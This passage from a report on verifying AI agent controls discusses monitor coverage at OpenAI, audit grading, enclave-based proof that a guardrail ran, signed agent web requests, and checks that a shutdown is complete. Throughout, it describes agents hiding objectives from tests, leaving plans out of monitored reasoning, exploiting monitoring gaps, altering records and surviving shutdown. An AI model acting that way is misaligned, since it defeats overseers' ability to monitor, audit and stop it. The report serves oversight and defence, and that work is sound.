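The pilot also produced a rare outside estimate of coverage. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports METR's estimate that 75 to 94 per cent of traffic from OpenAI's internal agents running on GPT-5.5, or on models at least as powerful, was eligible for monitoring. This is not directly comparable with OpenAI's statement in March 2026 that less than 0.1 per cent of its internal coding traffic went unmonitored. OpenAI's figure covered coding traffic in March, when it used GPT-5.4 as its monitor, while METR's covered agents of all kinds several months later, but only those on more powerful models. Both figures could be correct, so the difference does not show that OpenAI's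 claim was false or that coverage fell.

"Eligible" is also a weaker word than "monitored", because a monitor might fail to check eligible traffic. A buyer would also want to know how much misbehaviour the monitor misses, and IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI acknowledges it cannot yet confidently measure this in real traffic. If a monitor covers 85 per cent of traffic and catches 80 per cent of the misbehaviour there, it catches 68 per cent overall, assuming misbehaviour is equally common in the uncovered traffic. That assumption would not hold for an agent that deliberately looked for a gap.

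In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators access similar to employees', according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*. If evaluators get that access, the terms on which they can publish their findings may matter more than the access itself.

### Whether laws assume evidence that auditors cannot get

Seth and Sankarapu argue that recent AI laws assume a kind of evidence that outside auditors cannot obtain. They rank access on a five-step scale, from a model's observable behaviour through documents to its internals. For each law or policy, they compare the access its claims seem to require with the access independent evaluators routinely have, and call the difference the "audit gap". They give California's SB 53 their worst rating.

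The case for giving auditors inside access is most convincing when a developer claims that something is absent, such as a hidden objective. A model that hides its objective whenever someone tests it produces the same test results as a model that has none. More tests of the same kind cannot distinguish the two, so an auditor would need evidence from inside the model.

Seth and Sankarapu's reading of the law is less convincing. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, but it does not require them to prove that a model has no hidden objective. They acknowledge that a company can comply with a law even if nobody can verify the underlying claim. They checked only four of the 21 instruments in their inventory against the original text, though SB 53 was one of them. Their measure of routine access is based on voluntary agreements from 2024 and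 2025 and excludes one-off arrangements, so it does not reflect METR's work in 2026.

Most claims about agent controls are much easier to check than claims about a model's hidden motives. Auditors can use tests and logs to establish whether a payment waited for approval, whether model output stopped within 35 seconds, or whether a company approved a fictitious testing firm. They do not need to know what the model was trying to achieve. Seth and Sankarapu themselves accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrow, well-specified claims.

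Their objection does apply to controls that need the model's cooperation, such as OpenAI's confirmation policy, because a model might ask for consent more reliably when it suspects a test. It also applies to monitors that read a model's reasoning, since the model could leave out its real plan. It does not apply to a payment limit in the accounting software, unless the agent finds a way to change the limit.

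Looking inside the model could help with these harder cases. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which simple detectors that read a model's internal activity caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest ones. Most alerts could still be false, because deception may be rare in practice. If one response in 10,000 is deceptive, a million responses contain 100 deceptive ones. The detector would catch at least 95 of them but also flag about 10,000 honest responses, so fewer than one alert in 100 would be real. It would be more useful for choosing what to investigate than for certifying that a model is honest.

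Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary pilot in which outside verifiers reproduce a developer's internal evidence about one specific claim, such as whether a model reliably refuses to help with a biological weapon. Verifiers would publish the result even if they could not reproduce the evidence. Seth and Sankarapu expect the simpler checks to work now on models of up to about 70 billion parameters, but they do not expect the full set to work yet on the largest models. They concede that a developer could train a model to pass the checks.

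### Proposals for grading audits

A buyer needs to know whether "independently audited" means six days on site or several years. Brundage and colleagues propose grading audits by how much confidence they provide. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades an audit's independence. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) grades the evidence for a single agent as one company has deployed it.

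| Proposal | Lowest grade | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | A few weeks on one system, largely trusting the company's account | Continuous checks designed to expose deliberate deception |
| Ghanem and Al-Bander | Self-review with the same AI model, based on the agent's own account | An outsider with enforceable access, checks that use no AI model, and records nobody could have fabricated |
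| Hsu and colleagues | A profile compiled from the deployer's own evidence | The deployer's tests, run again by an independent assessor |

Brundage and colleagues set their second level as the near-term goal for the most advanced companies. An audit at this level takes months. Auditors reproduce some of the company's internal tests, interview staff in several departments and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. They can catch carelessness and selective reporting, but not a well-planned deception. METR's exercises mostly fit the first level, though its access to code in the OpenAI pilot was closer to the second.

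The estimated cost is $300,000 to $600,000 at the first level and $1 million or more at the second. OpenAI can easily afford that, but a small agent developer cannot. The proposal covers companies that train frontier models, so it would apply to HubSpot's agents only through the models they use.

Ghanem and Al-Bander give separate grades from 0 to 3 for who controls the auditor, how much technology the auditor's AI tools share with the agent, and who could have altered the evidence. The lowest becomes the overall grade. METR's investigation at OpenAI would probably score fairly well on control of the auditor, since METR is a separate organisation that took no payment. It would score badly on shared technology wherever METR relied on Sol to analyse the behaviour of OpenAI's agents. It would get at most 1 for the evidence, because OpenAI held the records and agents had altered some of them.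 The overall grade would be 0 or 1, which seems harsh for such informative work. The separate grades are more useful because they show which weaknesses to fix, for example by repeating the analysis with another company's model.

Shared technology matters because similar models tend to miss the same things. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that *n* reviewers whose errors have a correlation of *ρ* are equivalent to *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent reviewers. With a correlation of 0.5, ten AI reviewers are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them is equivalent to more than two. They also calculate that a conventional internal audit of an agent would find only 5.9 per cent of the faults it could in principle detect. This last figure is illustrative because they assumed its inputs, including that 90 per cent of one reviewer's misses come from causes it shares with the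 agent.

The scheme from Hsu and colleagues, a working draft aimed at banks, would suit the machinery maker best. The deployer states what its agent may do, how independently it may act, in what setting and under which controls, and each part must be testable. For example, the claim that a person approves each payment fails if the logs show that the person approves them reflexively. So does the claim that a guardrail is in place if it appears in the documents but not in the running configuration.

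Any of these grades can go out of date quickly. Hsu and colleagues propose that a profile expire after a set period, or earlier if a new model, tool or permission changes the agent enough. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so a three-month audit of the first would have ended after customers could switch to the second. Brundage and colleagues suggest periodic audits for things that change slowly, such as who can order a halt, and automated checks for things that change from week to week. An automated check of the invoice agent could send it a set of forged invoices after every update.

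## Technical proof that a control ran

An audit takes days or months, and the customer then has to trust the auditor and hope that nothing has changed since. Cryptography lets the customer check a narrower claim, about one response or one web request, without an auditor. Researchers have built such a proof for guardrails, and some commercial agents already sign their web requests. The closest equivalent for stop controls is an independent inspection after a shutdown.

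### Proving that a guardrail ran

A company that uses an agent over the internet cannot see whether the developer has left a guardrail on. The developer could publish the whole agent, but its instructions and set-up may be trade secrets. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to prove that a particular guardrail ran while keeping the rest of the agent private. The method uses an enclave, an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from all other software. The hardware can also sign an attestation, a statement identifying the program that ran inside the enclave.

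The method relies on hashes, which are short strings computed from data. In practice, any change to the data changes the hash.

1. The developer puts a public guardrail, *g*, inside a wrapper program whose code is also public. Everything entering or leaving the agent has to pass through the wrapper, including calls to tools.
2. The developer loads the wrapper into the enclave, and the hardware computes a hash of it, called the measurement *m*.
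3. The developer loads its private agent, which the measurement does not cover.
4. A user sends a request, *x*, and the agent produces a response, *r*. The wrapper computes a hash of *x* and *r* together, and the hardware signs a document containing this hash and *m*.
5. The user checks that the signature is genuine, that *m* matches the value computed from the published code, and that the hash matches the request and response.

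Jin and colleagues tested this with OpenClaw in an enclave on Amazon's cloud. They altered the guardrail's code in 10 trials, the signed document in 100 and the response in another 100, and the checks detected every change. This is good evidence that the checks work as designed, but the trials did not include an attack on the hardware.

Running in the enclave increased the delay by 34 per cent on average. In one test, generating a response took about 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1. Producing the signed document took another tenth of a second, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The server cost $0.192 an hour, about 18.5 times as much as the ordinary server used for comparison. Running it continuously for a month would cost about $140 instead of $8, excluding language model fees. That difference is small for a company that pays suppliers, though it might deter a hobbyist.

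### Why the proof does not show that the guardrail works

The content filter in these tests, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54 per cent of the unsafe items in a set of chatbot conversations, so a user could receive an unsafe response with a valid proof that the filter ran. About 41 per cent of the items it flagged as unsafe were safe. Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can also practise against a copy until a harmful response gets through. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety.

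The proof is more useful when the guardrail is a fixed rule. Suppose the invoice agent's wrapper rejects any payment above 50,000 that has no recorded approval. Applying this rule doesn't require guessing whether a payment is dangerous, so proof that it ran with the right settings is nearly proof that no payment that breaks it passed through the wrapper. But the developer could run a second copy of the agent outside the enclave, with its own access to the bank. That copy would produce no proofs, and the machinery maker might never notice. To prevent this, the bank or accounting software would have to refuse any payment without a valid proof.

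The proof also doesn't cover the language models. In the tests, both Llama Guard and the agent's model, GPT-5.1, ran on outside services. The wrapper's code can show which service it contacts, but the user has to trust that service to run the model it names. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards and research, describes a method called SVIP for attesting that a specific model produced a specific output, which could partly solve this problem.

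The private agent could also get around the wrapper by running commands inside the enclave. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers add only text instructions, not code. Their public demonstration was a bot on the messaging service Telegram. The signed document covered the bot's response but not the user's question, so someone could present a genuine "no" as the answer to a different question.

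Users still have to trust Amazon to measure the program and protect the signing keys. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the strength of an attestation also depends on the enclave's design and on an up-to-date record of the approved software. Every update to the guardrail changes *m*, so users need to know which new value to expect and why it changed.

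*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes AEGIS, a system that attests whether the observed actions of an agent on a supercomputer stayed within limits derived from its authorised job. This is closer to what a buyer wants to know. A version for the invoice agent might attest that it paid only the invoices it was given, though the result would still depend on somebody writing the right limits.

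No major agent developer appears to offer its customers proof-of-guardrail. It remains a research demonstration by the company Sahara AI and the University of Southern California, although the code is public. The hardware it relies on is already widely used commercially, mostly to keep data secret. Phones use it to protect fingerprints and other biometric data, and cloud companies rent it out.

### How a website recognises an agent

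Signed web requests are already in commercial use. They help a website, such as a supplier's online shop, tell whose agent is visiting. Websites have usually relied on the name a visitor's software gives, which anyone can copy, or on the visitor's internet address, which may belong to a cloud company with many customers.

RFC 9421, a standard published in February 2024, specifies how to sign web messages. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) adapts it for agents and other bots. The proposal, usually called Web Bot Auth, is a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google, and both companies have an interest in how websites treat bots.

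The company running the agent creates a pair of keys, keeps the private key secret, and publishes the public key at a fixed address on its website. The agent's software uses the private key to sign parts of each request, including the name of the site it is visiting. It then adds the signature to the request, along with a list of the signed parts, the signature's creation and expiry times, an identifier for the key, and the address of the public key.

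The receiving site fetches the public key from that address, or uses a saved copy, and checks the signature. If the signature is valid and the address belongs to OpenAI, then someone holding OpenAI's private key signed the request.

An eavesdropper might copy a signed request and send it again. If the signature covers only the site's name, it stays valid for any page on that site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. OpenAI's signatures allow less reuse. The one on the ChatGPT agent request that Willison captured in August 2025 also covered the page and the type of request, and it expired after an hour.

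That signature did not cover the body of the request, which usually contains what someone has entered in a form. An encrypted connection normally protects the body in transit, so the gap matters more in a later dispute. If ChatGPT agent ordered 500 bearings instead of 50, such a signature could show that it submitted the order page, but not what quantity it entered. A company can add a hash of the body to the signature, but the draft does not require it.

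The draft also has no way to revoke a stolen key immediately. The company can remove the key from its website, but other sites may still accept it until they refresh their saved copies. In the draft's example, sites can keep a copy for a day.

### Which agents sign their requests

According to Staufer and colleagues, only one of 30 products, ChatGPT agent, signed its requests at the end of 2025. Seven products published stable names and internet addresses that websites could check, while six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser.

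More agents now sign their web requests. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* states that this newer browser also signs its requests, though at launch it could not log in to websites or complete payments. In May 2026, Google added instructions for checking its agents' signatures. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* states that Google signs only some requests from Google-Agent, the name its hosted agents use, and recommends that websites also keep checking IP addresses.

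Companies that rent out browsers for agents have also adopted request signing. Kernel's *Web Bot Auth* describes a browser extension that signs the requests customers' agents send. Cloudflare reports that the team behind Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore wants each customer to sign separately, so that websites can tell the customers' agents apart.

The evidence is weaker for Anthropic. Fingerprint's *Bot directory* labels Cloudflare's hosted browser "Signed", but it labels Claude-User, which fetches web pages for Claude's users, "Verified". This suggests that Claude-User identifies itself by some means other than a signature.

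Many websites can check signatures without building their own tools, because services such as Cloudflare, Akamai and Vercel do it for them. Engineers at the ticket company SeatGeek built their own check and compared its results with those of Cloudflare's software to find mistakes. For example, a site could reject a genuine agent if its check included a web address's search terms in a part of the signature that should leave them out.

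### What a signature leaves unknown

Meunier and Major point out that a valid signature does not show that the agent is harmless or that anybody authorised the request. The signature also does not identify the person using the agent. They advise against giving individuals their own keys, because websites could use the keys to track people.

Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* classifies the product as an "intermediary", meaning that many end users can direct it. A fraudster using ChatGPT agent to place fake orders would therefore produce the same kind of signature as an honest buyer. The supplier could at least report the time and page to OpenAI, which might be able to find the account. Cloudflare's *Verified bots* describes an experiment that forwards information about end users, so that websites could apply their rules to the person responsible for a request.

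A signature also does not show which software is running. According to *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), an agent can present valid credentials while running a compromised model. An ordinary scripted program could also use an agent's identity with no language model involved, according to *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026). A website therefore cannot tell from the signature whether the agent has an approval gate or resists prompt injection.

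Signing is also voluntary, so Amazon, for example, could use it to recognise Comet only if Perplexity chose to sign. Meunier and Major designed the system for honest operators and state that a missing signature is not evidence that a visitor is a bot, a human or trying to hide.

### Confirming that a shutdown is complete

Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, proposes a shutdown procedure that covers both an agent and the work it has already started, followed by an independent check that nothing has survived. Lu, who works at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, wrote the proposal for tests of AI systems, not for products in use.

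The shutdown procedure requires a record of every task the agent starts, schedules or passes to another agent, and of the permissions each task uses. When someone orders a shutdown, a controller uses this record to cancel running and pending tasks, disable schedules and revoke access. A separate verifier then checks for programs still running, tasks still pending and credentials that still work. Neither the agent nor the software that carried out the shutdown may alter the verifier's criteria or records.

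Lu argues that such checks can be much easier than the agent's own work. To see whether a program is still running, the verifier doesn't need to understand how the agent planned to complete its task.

Suppose the machinery maker's clerk stops the invoice agent on Thursday afternoon, after noticing that it has accepted a forged invoice. A verifier could make these checks.

| What might survive | How to check |
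|---|---|
| A program uploading payments | List the programs running on the agent's computer |
| A payment scheduled for Friday | Read the bank's own list of pending payments |
| A trigger that restarts the agent when an email arrives | Inspect the triggers, then send a harmless test email |
| Work passed to another agent | Compare the task record with what the other agent is doing |
| Access to the bank | Try a harmless request with the old credential, which the bank should refuse |
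| A saved note to pay the remaining invoices | Read the agent's stored memory before restarting it |

The order of the steps matters too. If a backup program takes over payments whenever the agent stops responding, stopping the agent first would start the backup, so Lu recommends disabling the backup first. Verification should come after an emergency stop so that it doesn't delay the stop.

The bank's records are especially useful because neither the agent nor its developer can normally edit them. The machinery maker should also repeat the checks on Friday morning, since a job scheduled overnight would not show up among Thursday's running programs.

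These checks confirm only what the verifier looks for. If the agent has copied a password that nobody recorded, every check in the table could pass while the agent's programs still have access.

Lu presents a design but reports no tests of how often it would miss something. The design may also be harder to use with a commercial product than in a laboratory. The machinery maker can list the programs on its own computers, but with ChatGPT agent it would have to rely on OpenAI for that list, because OpenAI hosts the computer the agent uses.

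No commercial stop control appears to include an independent check of this kind. OpenAI's Control Room and CrowdStrike's switch would benefit from one, because they currently only cut an agent off from its model. A deployer can already make many of the checks by hand. A vendor could give outsiders stronger evidence by running the verifier in an enclave and having the hardware sign its findings, though this would not show that the list of checks was complete.

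### Why customer restrictions are harder to prove

Nothing comparable appears to be available for customer restrictions. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) comes closest. It proposes a token that would link an agent to its user's existing credentials without revealing the user's identity. A newspaper's website could then let the agent read articles its user has paid for. The token would show that the user has a subscription, but not whether the agent's developer had checked who the user was.

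An enclave could, in principle, run a public identity-checking program and prove that the program had approved a particular applicant. This would help websites that deal only with verified customers. Proving that the provider had admitted nobody else would be much harder, because the provider could open accounts without using the program. Even a complete set of proofs could not show that customers had told the truth about their purpose or were not reselling their access.
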